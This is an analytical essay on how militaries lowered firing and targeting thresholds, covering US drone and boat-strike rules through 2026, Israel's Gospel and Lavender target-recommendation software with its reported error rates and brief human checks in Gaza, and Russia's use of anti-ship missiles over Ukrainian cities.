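The attack on the Stark also supports a lower firing threshold less than it first seems to. The crew failed to take several steps that would have harmed no one, such as sending a warning at 43 miles, manning the weapons consoles and switching the defensive gun out of standby. Better watchkeeping might have protected the ship under the old rules of engagement. The navy responded by stressing the right to fire first, although limits on firing had not caused the disaster.

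Harmless steps do not always show whether an aircraft is hostile, however. Rogers's crew warned the airliner repeatedly and aimed a fire-control radar at it, but learned nothing because an airliner could not be expected to respond. Measures that commanders take before an aircraft appears are more useful. These include reliable flight schedules, live links to other ships, and safe corridors for friendly aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended. The British inquiry's reviewer also asked for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

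### Losses since 2024

Recent losses suggest that armed forces have only partly learned these lessons. On 22 December 2024 the Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea during operations against Yemen's Houthi forces. Both aviators ejected and survived. Three days later, Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijan Airlines flight near Grozny while Ukrainian drones were attacking the region. The aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin conceded in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded close to it.

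On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely (U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. A single pilot may have fired three missiles, one for each aircraft, according to early assessments in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. If so, Patriot's automatic mode was not involved, and the failure was in identification between allies.

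Three incidents are too few to show whether such mistakes have become rarer per flight. But in 2005 the Defense Science Board warned that Patriot crews in future wars would probably have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time, and the Kuwaiti incident happened in those conditions.

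## US armed drones, from terrorist leaders to suspected drug boats

A drone crew can watch a house or a car for days, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge an icon on a screen, so haste explains few of the mistakes in drone strikes. They depend more on how much information senior officials require before a strike. American officials have lowered and raised that requirement several times since 2001, and since September 2025 they have also attacked boats they accuse of carrying drugs.

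### Arming a surveillance aircraft

The Predator, which entered service in 1995, was a slow, propeller-driven aircraft with cameras and no weapons. In 2000 the CIA flew it over Afghanistan and filmed a tall man in white who might have been Osama bin Laden. General John Jumper, who had seen Predators used in the Balkans, started a programme to arm them with the Hellfire missile. The Hellfire was an anti-tank missile, and engineers had to change how it exploded before it could reliably kill people. In mid-2001 the planned version still could not hit a moving vehicle.

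The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that officials could not agree on who would give the order to fire from an armed Predator drone. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, asked what the chain of command would be and who would take the shot. Two senior colleagues said they would happily do it. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority. On 1 August 2001, a committee of deputy agency heads concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden or one of his deputies. On 4 September, cabinet members discussed whether the CIA or the Pentagon should have the authority to fire, but the armed Predator was not yet ready.

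After the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the CIA to kill al-Qaeda leaders without asking him about each one. Identifying targets soon became a problem. In February 2002 a CIA crew killed three men near Zhawar Kili in eastern Afghanistan, apparently because one was tall and the others seemed to defer to him. Local people said the men had been collecting scrap metal. A Pentagon spokeswoman said officials did not yet know who the men were but were convinced the target was appropriate. That November a Predator strike in Yemen killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda leader whom the CIA had been hunting by name, and five other people in his car. It was the first American drone strike away from a conventional battlefield.

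The Predator's successor, the Reaper, entered service in 2007. It carried far more weapons, and the air force described it as a hunter-killer from the start. Strikes had been an improvised use of the Predator, but the Reaper was designed for them. People could no longer object that strikes fell outside the aircraft's intended use, so any limit had to come from the rules about targets.

### Signature strikes

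In a signature strike, the crew attacks people because of how they behave, without knowing their names. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) traces the practice to early 2008, when Bush's advisers agreed to relax the rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. That summer Bush lowered the threshold again, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. One of his officials said of the new standard, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

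The government never published a list of signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected examples from anonymous officials, including training camps and convoys that looked like those of fleeing Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders. New America, a think tank that counts strikes from news reports, recorded 36 strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and 122 in 2010. Most were signature strikes.

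Barack Obama apparently did not know at first that he had authorised strikes on people the CIA had not necessarily identified. The Council on Foreign Relations repeats the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account of a briefing at which the CIA's deputy director said the agency could see military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama let the strikes continue. By 2012, according to The New York Times, he personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia but only about a third of those in Pakistan, and the CIA decided on the rest.

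A signature works much like the target profile of an autonomous weapon, except that people apply it, and it too can match innocent people. Many innocent men matched it in the tribal areas, where men commonly carried rifles and travelled in groups whether or not they belonged to the Taliban. In March 2011 a drone crew fired on a large gathering of men at Datta Khel and killed about 40. Local people said elders had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, while American officials insisted the dead were militants.

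All the casualty figures are disputed in similar ways. In 2016 the government reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which worked from local press reports, leaked documents and its own interviews, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths. The gap depends heavily on how each side classified unidentified men. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence cleared him. In 2016 the government denied following such a rule.

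### The presidential rules of 2013, 2017 and 2022

Before President Obama wrote general rules, a strike in Yemen or Somalia could need approval from seven decision-makers, including the president. Any one of them could stop it, according to a leaked study of strikes in 2011 and 2012 described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Obama set out a common procedure in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). President Trump replaced it with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), and President Biden replaced that in October 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*.

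| | 2013, Obama | 2017, Trump | 2022, Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a named target | The agency head, if other cabinet-level officials all agree and the president knows; otherwise the president | An official at the level set in an approved plan | The president |
| Targets without a name | Allowed under a plan the president has approved | A plan need not separate them from named targets | Need a special exception from the president |
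| Threat required | The target poses a continuing, imminent threat | The group does, or is already fighting the United States | The named person poses a continuing, imminent threat |
| Certainty about the target | Near certainty | Blacked out in the public text | Near certainty of membership in an approved group |
| Certainty that no bystander will be hurt | Near certainty | Near certainty | Near certainty |

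The last row makes the rules look more alike than they were. In the largest change of 2017, officials in Washington began approving a plan for a country, which could cover "a persistent campaign of direct action", and left individual strikes to others. The plans could also depart from the general standard. In 2021 The New York Times reported that some of Trump's plans required near certainty that a strike would not kill women or children, but only "reasonable certainty" that it would not kill civilian men. From his first day in office, Biden required White House approval for strikes while officials reviewed the system.

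The rules' standard of "near certainty" was not a guarantee, and they did not express it as a percentage. In December 2013, seven months after Obama signed the rules, a drone crew in Yemen fired on a wedding convoy and killed 12 men. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whose presence the CIA had not detected. The CIA also did not know which al-Qaeda members were inside, so signature strikes had continued under the 2013 rules.

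All three sets of rules also had exceptions that a president or commander could use. Obama's 2013 rules did not apply in "areas of active hostilities". In March 2017 Trump declared parts of Somalia such an area, which freed commanders there from the rules without changing their text. Biden's rules did not prevent strikes to defend American or partner forces under attack, which a regional command could normally approve itself.

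### The loosening of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met commanders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive giving them more freedom to choose targets. CBS News could not establish whether other commands had received the same directive.

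An official told Air Force Times that senior officers could now attack without White House approval if the government had already designated the target as terrorist (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*). Under Biden, some high-profile strikes had needed approval from senior officials in Washington (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*). The official said military leaders thought the old process had made them too slow to catch targets that moved. That complaint is reasonable, but another defence official acknowledged to CBS News that the lower threshold also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

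ProPublica, citing New America's monitoring, reports that strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, while deaths rose from 189 to up to 359. The average number of deaths per strike therefore fell from nine to about three. Commanders may have begun to attack smaller groups and lone men whom they would previously have left alone, as one would expect if approval became easier. But the death figures include militants as well as civilians, and deaths in remote mountains are easy to miss.

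The new rules probably explain only part of the increase. Forces in Puntland, a region of northern Somalia, had begun a ground offensive against the Islamic State at the end of 2024, and American aircraft supported it. Trump personally ordered a strike there on 1 February 2025, before Hegseth signed his directive. Some of the aircraft were crewed jets rather than drones.

A strike in Somalia shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the choice of targets. In September 2025 the US military announced that it had attacked an arms dealer for al-Shabaab, the country's main Islamist militia. Villagers told reporters that the missile had killed Omar Abdullahi, a clan elder known for mediating disputes. The military gave no further details, citing operational security.

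### Suspected smugglers as targets

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. Trump said they belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the State Department had designated as a terrorist organisation in February. Before that strike, the US Coast Guard had usually stopped suspected drug boats, searched them and arrested the crews, sometimes after disabling the engines with gunfire. The campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific.

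The president ordered the campaign, and the White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, to carry out the strikes. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials had told lawmakers they could carry out strikes without identifying the people on the boats. The military's announcements resemble descriptions of signature strikes. After a strike on 30 November 2026, Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, said that the boat had been on established smuggling routes and that "confirmed intelligence" linked it to trafficking. It gave no names, nationalities or exact location, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

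Coast Guard records suggest how often such judgements can be wrong. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the campaign, said that about a quarter of the boats the Coast Guard boards have no drugs. At the same error rate, about 18 of the 74 boats attacked by early December 2026 would have been carrying none. The number could be much lower if the military selects boats more carefully. When a boarding party finds no drugs, it can let the crew go, but a missile strike sinks most of the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

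Even if commanders require near certainty that no non-combatants will die, that rule offers little protection to people on a suspected drug boat, because commanders can satisfy it by classifying everyone aboard as enemy fighters.

### Is there an armed conflict with the cartels?

The administration told Congress in a notice that became public on 2 October 2025 that Trump had determined the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, meaning a war against organised groups rather than a state. The administration called suspected smugglers "unlawful combatants".

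Whether a strike is part of an armed conflict matters because different rules govern killing in war and in peace. Police may kill only as a last resort, while soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters who are asleep or retreating. Outside armed conflict, killing a suspected smuggler who threatens nobody is unlawful, however carefully the crew has identified him.

International courts recognise a non-international armed conflict only when the opposing group is organised enough to conduct military operations and the violence between the two sides is prolonged and intense. Some cartels might be organised enough, although many experts doubt that Tren de Aragua is. The requirement for prolonged and intense violence is harder to meet, because the cartels had not been fighting American forces. Geoffrey Corn, formerly the army's senior adviser on the law of war, told The New York Times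 that selling a dangerous product is different from an armed attack.

The administration's best argument is that the cartels are violent organisations whose drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. According to press accounts, the Justice Department also treated the drugs themselves as a lawful target in a classified opinion, because cartels use the proceeds to pay for violence. American aircraft had bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks for a similar reason. The oil was a disputed target, but the United States and the Islamic State were plainly already at war, and revenue from drugs cannot create a war by itself. Overdose deaths are also a weak justification for striking these boats, since fentanyl, the leading cause of those deaths, comes mostly over the land border from Mexico, while boats in the Caribbean mostly carry cocaine.

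NBC News reported in November 2025 that Southern Command's senior lawyer had concluded before the first strike that the campaign could be unlawful, and that more senior officials had overruled this advice. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns.

By early 2026 the government had changed its stated legal basis for the strikes. The White House's report to Congress on its uses of force in 2025 cites the president's constitutional powers and the right of self-defence, and does not mention an armed conflict with cartels. It also records no change in the groups covered by the 2001 law authorising force against al-Qaeda and its associates. Self-defence under international law requires an actual or imminent armed attack, so this argument faces much the same objection. The New York Times reported that the first boat had turned back before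 US forces attacked it.

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must normally end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. As the boat strikes approached that limit, administration officials said that it did not apply, because drones were carrying out most of the strikes from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. The administration was therefore claiming that the strikes were part of a war, which justified the killing, but were not "hostilities" that needed a vote. The two terms have separate legal definitions, so these claims do not strictly contradict each other. But under the same reasoning, a president could continue any campaign against people who cannot shoot back for more than 60 days without Congress's approval.

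### The strike on the survivors

The first missile on 2 September left two men alive, holding on to the capsized hull. About 40 minutes later Bradley ordered a second attack, which killed them. The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied it and said he had watched only the first strike live. Bradley told lawmakers he had received no such order.

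According to lawmakers and officials, Bradley reasoned that the hull might still contain cocaine and that another boat might rescue the men and their cargo. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw the video and said the men were trying to right the boat and "stay in the fight". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saw the same video and said they had no means of moving and were in clear distress.

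The law of war protects shipwrecked people, including enemy fighters, as long as they do not resume hostile acts. The Pentagon's manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Michael Schmitt, a former professor at the US Naval War College, told the Associated Press that killing people clinging to a boat was clearly unlawful. The Former JAGs Working Group, an association of retired military lawyers, said that if the reports were true, such an order would be a war crime, murder or both.

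Cotton's reading is hard to accept. Two unarmed men on a wreck were not attacking anyone, and most shipwrecked people would try to right their boat. Calling this "the fight" would make sense only if transporting cocaine were itself combat. If there was no armed conflict, the first strike was unlawful too, and the argument over the second concerns only two of the 11 deaths.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told ProPublica that Bradley had ordered thorough reviews of mistaken strikes and had been "a model". If Bryant is right, Bradley's good habits were little safeguard once his superiors had classed smugglers with enemy fighters.

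Six weeks later, two men survived an attack on a semi-submersible vessel. The navy picked them up, and the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence. The administration had just told Congress that such men were combatants in a war, but it did not detain or prosecute these two.

### Counting the dead

News organisations base their totals for the boat campaign mainly on the military's announcements. By 4 October 2026 the Associated Press had counted at least 235 dead in 70 strikes, according to CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says* (2026). The 73rd disclosed strike, on 30 November, killed six more people. Inquisitr notes that the Associated Press then counted at least 246 deaths and the news agency UPI at least 249. Another strike on 5 December killed two and brought the total to at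 least 248 (CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026)). These figures are fairly reliable for the number of announced strikes, but they cannot show who the victims were or whether there were other strikes.

The Pentagon counts none of the people killed in the 2025 boat strikes as civilians. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) describes an unreleased report to Congress that gives this finding for more than 120 deaths. The same report counted 153 civilians killed by American strikes in Yemen in the spring of 2025, while the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238. The figure of zero for the boats therefore follows from how the Pentagon classifies the people on board. The Intercept also reports that an officer from the Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some of those killed on 2 September may have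 been victims of human trafficking.

### Which changes are connected

In February 2025, the same month as the Africa Command directive, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He said he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief" and was looking for better lawyers. The boat strikes began about six months later. The evidence for connections between these events varies, though their timing suggests a single policy.

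The connection is clearest in Somalia, where Hegseth gave the commanders who ran the strikes more freedom to choose targets. More generally, unnamed current and former officials told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the level of approval needed for strikes and broadened the categories of targets.

Trump himself widened the target category for the boat strikes, and Hegseth passed the order to Bradley, so the strikes did not come from local commanders using their new freedom. The president also wanted the wider use in 1953, when Eisenhower was considering the bomb for Korea. The terrorist designations connect the boats to the earlier campaigns, and the White House uses them to describe its targets at sea. The designations allow the government to freeze assets and prosecute supporters, but do not authorise killing. The White House also calls the restored 2017 rules its framework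 for "direct action", without saying whether they governed the boat strikes.

The lawyers' dismissal is harder to link to any particular strike. The services' top lawyers oversee legal staff and training, while lawyers at the regional commands and on the Joint Staff advise on individual operations. Nobody has shown that the three dismissed officers would have reviewed the boat campaign. If NBC's account is correct, Southern Command's lawyer still objected months after the dismissals, but superiors overruled the lawyer.

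Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argues that Hegseth deliberately weakened the posts meant to keep the armed forces within the law, and cuts to civilian-harm staff followed in the same months. Hegseth's own explanation partly supports this, as he presented the dismissals as a way to clear obstacles to orders. The dismissals may well have made other military lawyers more cautious about objecting. Showing this would require comparing the legal advice on strikes before and after February 2025, and almost all of that advice is secret.

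## AI-generated target lists and looser strike rules in Gaza

American officials widened their drone campaigns by changing who counted as an enemy and who could approve a strike. The Israeli military made similar changes in Gaza, but it also had software that could propose targets much faster than its analysts could. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. By September 2026, Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 73,000 Palestinian dead, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026).

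Two programs, the Gospel and Lavender, have drawn most of the attention. Both are decision-support systems, so a person has to approve each strike. The dispute is over how meaningful that approval was.

### How the two programs work

The Gospel is software that proposes buildings as targets. The Israeli military publicly described it in November 2023 as a tool that quickly recommends targets to an analyst, but has said little about the data it uses. According to The Conversation, a former intelligence officer called the result "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, who headed the military until January 2023, said the software had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

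Nearly everything known about Lavender, a program that rates people for signs of militancy, comes from Abraham (2024). *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, relied on six anonymous intelligence officers. They said that Israel collected surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, and that engineers trained the program on data about known militants. The program then looked for people with similar patterns, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reported that the training data included civil-defence workers. If so, the program may have learned to associate rescue workers' habits with militancy.

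Officers chose a score above which a person counted as a suspected militant. At its peak the list reportedly held 37,000 names. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked listed men and alerted the military when they entered their family homes. The officers said the military preferred to strike men there because they were easier to find.

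One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour a name, the work would take 18 officers a year. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, complained in a 2021 book, published under a pen name, of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. A 20-second check removes that bottleneck but defeats most of the purpose of vetting a deliberate strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time to check, but there is no such time pressure when the target is a junior fighter asleep at home.

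### The order of 7 October

Israel loosened its strike rules before its military came to rely on Lavender. According to a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), at 1 p.m. on the day of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers new authority to order strikes that risked the lives of up to 20 civilians each. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They had sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more.

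The order also widened the range of targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers, but officers could now attack the lowest-ranking fighters. They could strike a fighter at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when he was alone outside, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*.

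Other safeguards weakened at the same time. Israeli forces had often dropped a small charge on a roof to warn residents to leave, but now did so much less. The Forward describes a strike without warning that killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, and 20 members of his extended family. He had escaped an attempt on his life in 2014 because of such warnings. The military had previously watched a building to estimate how many civilians were inside, but now often relied on a crude model based on phone use across the whole neighbourhood.

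The limit on each strike did not cap the total number of civilians put at risk. Officers could have risked 20 civilians for each of 37,000 names, or 740,000 people, about a third of Gaza's population, without breaking it. Kingsley reports that on 8 October the high command set an overall cap of 500 civilians endangered per day, but dropped it two days later.

*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, by the London monitoring group Airwars, counts 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars had never recorded close to that many in a comparable period of any other war. In November the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger to kill a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat, but the rules remained much looser than before the war.

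### What the Israeli military confirms and denies

Israel's military, the IDF, responded to the Lavender report in April 2024 by saying that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definitions, and that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm case by case. According to SpaceWar, a military spokesman added that both an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target.

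SpaceWar points out that there is little difference between a database and a target list, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas's military wing. The IDF also denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. Abraham describes a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv that is hard to reconcile with this denial. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data-science centre explained how a program finds unknown militants by their resemblance to known ones, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He also said that people made the final decision, which is consistent with the IDF's reply.

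| Claim | Evidence for it | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel recommends targets | The military's own description | Confirms |
| Lavender exists | Anonymous officers | Confirms, but calls it a database |
| Lavender scores people as likely militants | Anonymous officers and the 2023 lecture | Denies using AI to predict who is a militant |
| The list reached 37,000 names | Anonymous officers | Denies that it was a list of approved targets |
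| Some checks took 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Replies that its directives require an independent check |
| Strike rules changed after 7 October | The New York Times, from over 100 interviews | Confirms, but says its methods stayed lawful |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a strike | The New York Times and anonymous officers | Denies any automatic permission |

The argument resumed in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*). According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, the soldiers describe the "NAZA number", which was how many civilian deaths the army deemed acceptable for a strike. Balmer reports that officers in the film also spoke of targeting based on thousands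 of hacked phones, and said the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger a strike.

The film is not fully independent of the 2024 article. Yuval Abraham wrote the article and co-directed the film, and the directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier investigations. A separate team at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to choose or vet targets. The claims about strike rules therefore have much firmer support than the claims about how Lavender works.

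The IDF objects that the film cites no directives and gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). A military official told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages, from intelligence analysis to a review after the strike, and that the people in the film worked only in the first. Planners at later stages may lower an analyst's estimate of civilian deaths by choosing another weapon or time, or by using newer evacuation data. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, likewise doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

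This is a fair point about the casualty estimates, because an analyst who saw a figure of 100 may not know what the commander finally accepted. But it is a weak reply to the claims about Lavender, because analysts use Lavender in the first stage, and an intelligence officer is well placed to say how long the check took.

The official also thought that a witness had mistaken an authorisation threshold, above which a more senior commander must sign off, for permission to kill that many people. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF similarly said in its formal rebuttal that no binding directive automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths. Both sides could be describing the same order. If a mid-ranking officer may risk up to 20 civilians' lives without asking a superior, that number is formally a threshold, but it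 works as permission if he approves nearly every strike below it. Settling the matter would require records of how many proposed strikes officers refused, which the IDF has not published.

One of the film's most serious claims is that some strikes put 500 civilians at risk. In its rebuttal, the IDF denies this and says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected anything close to 500 civilian deaths. Outsiders cannot check either statement.

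### How many of the names were wrong?

Abraham's sources said Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people with little or no connection to a militant group. Not all of them died, since the military did not strike everyone on the list.

The 10% error rate is a weak figure. Ynetnews notes that it comes from the intelligence unit's own random sample, and Abraham puts that sample at several hundred names. The sample's size is the lesser problem. If the unit checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

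How the staff decided that a name was right matters more. As far as anyone outside knows, they compared Lavender's output with other Israeli intelligence, so an error in data common to both could pass as a correct match. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and employed police and clerks as well as fighters. The staff could therefore count a policeman as a correct match even if the law of war protected him as a civilian.

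The sample also dates from about the first two weeks of the war. Hundreds of thousands of people then fled their homes, moved in with relatives and shared or replaced their phones. Lavender reportedly treated frequently changing phones and addresses as one sign of being a militant, but during a mass displacement much of the population does this. Unless staff kept sampling, they could not have known whether the 90% accuracy had lasted.

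A strike can miss the intended person even when the name on the list is correct. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. In 2024, Human Rights Watch also examined whether phone location data alone is accurate enough for a strike.

### Moving the score threshold

One of Abraham's sources said that the total kept changing because it depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. When the military used a broader definition, the program began to flag police officers and civil-defence workers.

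Lowering the threshold does more damage than the average error rate suggests, because the added names have lower scores than those already on the list. Suppose Gaza had 40,000 militants and 500,000 other adult men. With the reported figures, Lavender would have listed 33,300 militants and 3,700 civilians. Now suppose officers lower the threshold to catch more militants, and the list then includes 2% of the civilian men, or 10,000, instead of 0.74%.

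| | Reported figures | Lower threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Militants listed | 33,300 | 36,000 |
| Civilians listed | 3,700 | 10,000 |
| Total names | 37,000 | 46,000 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 10% | 22% |

The list grows by 9,000 names, of which 6,300 (70%) are civilians. An officer who still believed the 90% figure would have no reason to check the new names more carefully than the old ones.

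One intelligence officer recalled constant pressure to provide more targets, according to Ynetnews. Changing the cutoff score may look like a technical adjustment, but it affects who can be killed in the same way as a new rule of engagement. There is no public record of what scores the military used, who set them, or whether anyone repeated the accuracy test afterwards.

### Software or rules?

A hypothetical example separates the effect of errors in the target list from the effect of looser strike rules. Suppose the military carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, each strike kills the listed man and four civilian bystanders, and 10% of the men are wrongly listed. The strikes kill 4,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified men, a total of 4,100 civilians. With a perfect list, 4,000 civilians would die if the military still carried out 1,000 strikes, and 3,600 would die if it cancelled the 100 mistaken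 ones. A perfect list would therefore prevent between 2% and 12% of the civilian deaths, while a rule against striking junior fighters when they are with their families would prevent most of them.

The timing also points to the looser rules, more than to Lavender, as the cause of the civilian deaths. Officers received their new authority within hours of the Hamas attack, while Abraham's sources say Lavender got sweeping approval about two weeks later. Air forces have also killed huge numbers of civilians without such software, as American bombers did in Tokyo.

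But the calculation takes the 1,000 strikes as given, and the software helps to explain how there could be so many. Kingsley reports that Israel used up much of its stock of vetted targets within days. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the head of the military, told ministers that Israel had hit 1,500 targets from the air. According to an Israeli newspaper account repeated in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. That total was more than twice the number attacked in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

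Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders intended mass killing, that AI gave them the means, and that killing on this scale would have been impossible without it. The last claim goes too far, because Netanyahu reportedly answered Halevi that he did not care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings, which it could do without a target list. The software probably mattered most for strikes on junior fighters, because analysts could not have built thousands of individual files in a few weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise finds that Israel used these tools more for speed than accuracy.

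The IDF could have used the same software under stricter rules. Officers could have used Lavender's scores to decide whom to investigate, spent hours on each file, and attacked only men they found away from their families. That would roughly match the IDF's description of Lavender as a database that helps analysts. With those rules, officers would have carried out far fewer strikes, so a government that wanted thousands of targets in a month had to accept weaker checks or use many more analysts.

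In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender itself violates humanitarian law. A high error rate does not by itself make an attack unlawful. But the duty of precaution supports at least part of their case, because a 20-second check is not enough when an officer knows that one name in ten is wrong and has time to look further.

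Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional, not a by-product, and cite a United Nations commission that has called it genocide. The IDF denies this intent. If the directors are right, mission creep is the wrong description, because the weapons and the software did what the leadership wanted. The officers' testimony is good evidence that they expected civilian deaths, but weaker evidence of why the leadership accepted them. The written orders, records of refused strikes and the software's settings would be better evidence of the leadership's reasons, but Israel holds all of them.

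## Anti-ship missiles over cities, and drones that find their own targets

The dispute over Gaza is mainly about how officers chose their targets. In Ukraine, Russia has also used missiles that could not reliably hit the targets their crews chose. From the spring of 2022, Russian bombers fired Kh-22s, Soviet missiles designed to sink aircraft carriers, at targets in Ukrainian cities. Ground crews did the same with S-300 anti-aircraft missiles. The small drones that both armies now use in huge numbers are far more accurate, but engineers are gradually automating work that pilots used to do.

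### How a ship-seeking radar behaves over a city

The Kh-22 dates from the 1960s, is nearly 12 metres long and carries a warhead of about 950 kilograms. A bomber releases it at an altitude of up to 14 kilometres, and it climbs to about 22 kilometres before diving steeply on its target, according to Defence24, a Polish defence news site. The Maritime Executive notes that its radar was meant to lock onto large steel ships during the dive. The missile has a secondary role against land targets, but it was not designed to identify buildings.

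A radar seeker sends out pulses and measures the echoes. Open water reflects most of each pulse away from the missile, so its echo is weak and fairly even. A warship's steel walls and decks meet at right angles, and these corners reflect the pulse straight back. An aircraft carrier therefore produces one very strong echo against a faint background. Steering towards the strongest echo near the expected position is usually enough, so the seeker needs no information about what a carrier looks like.

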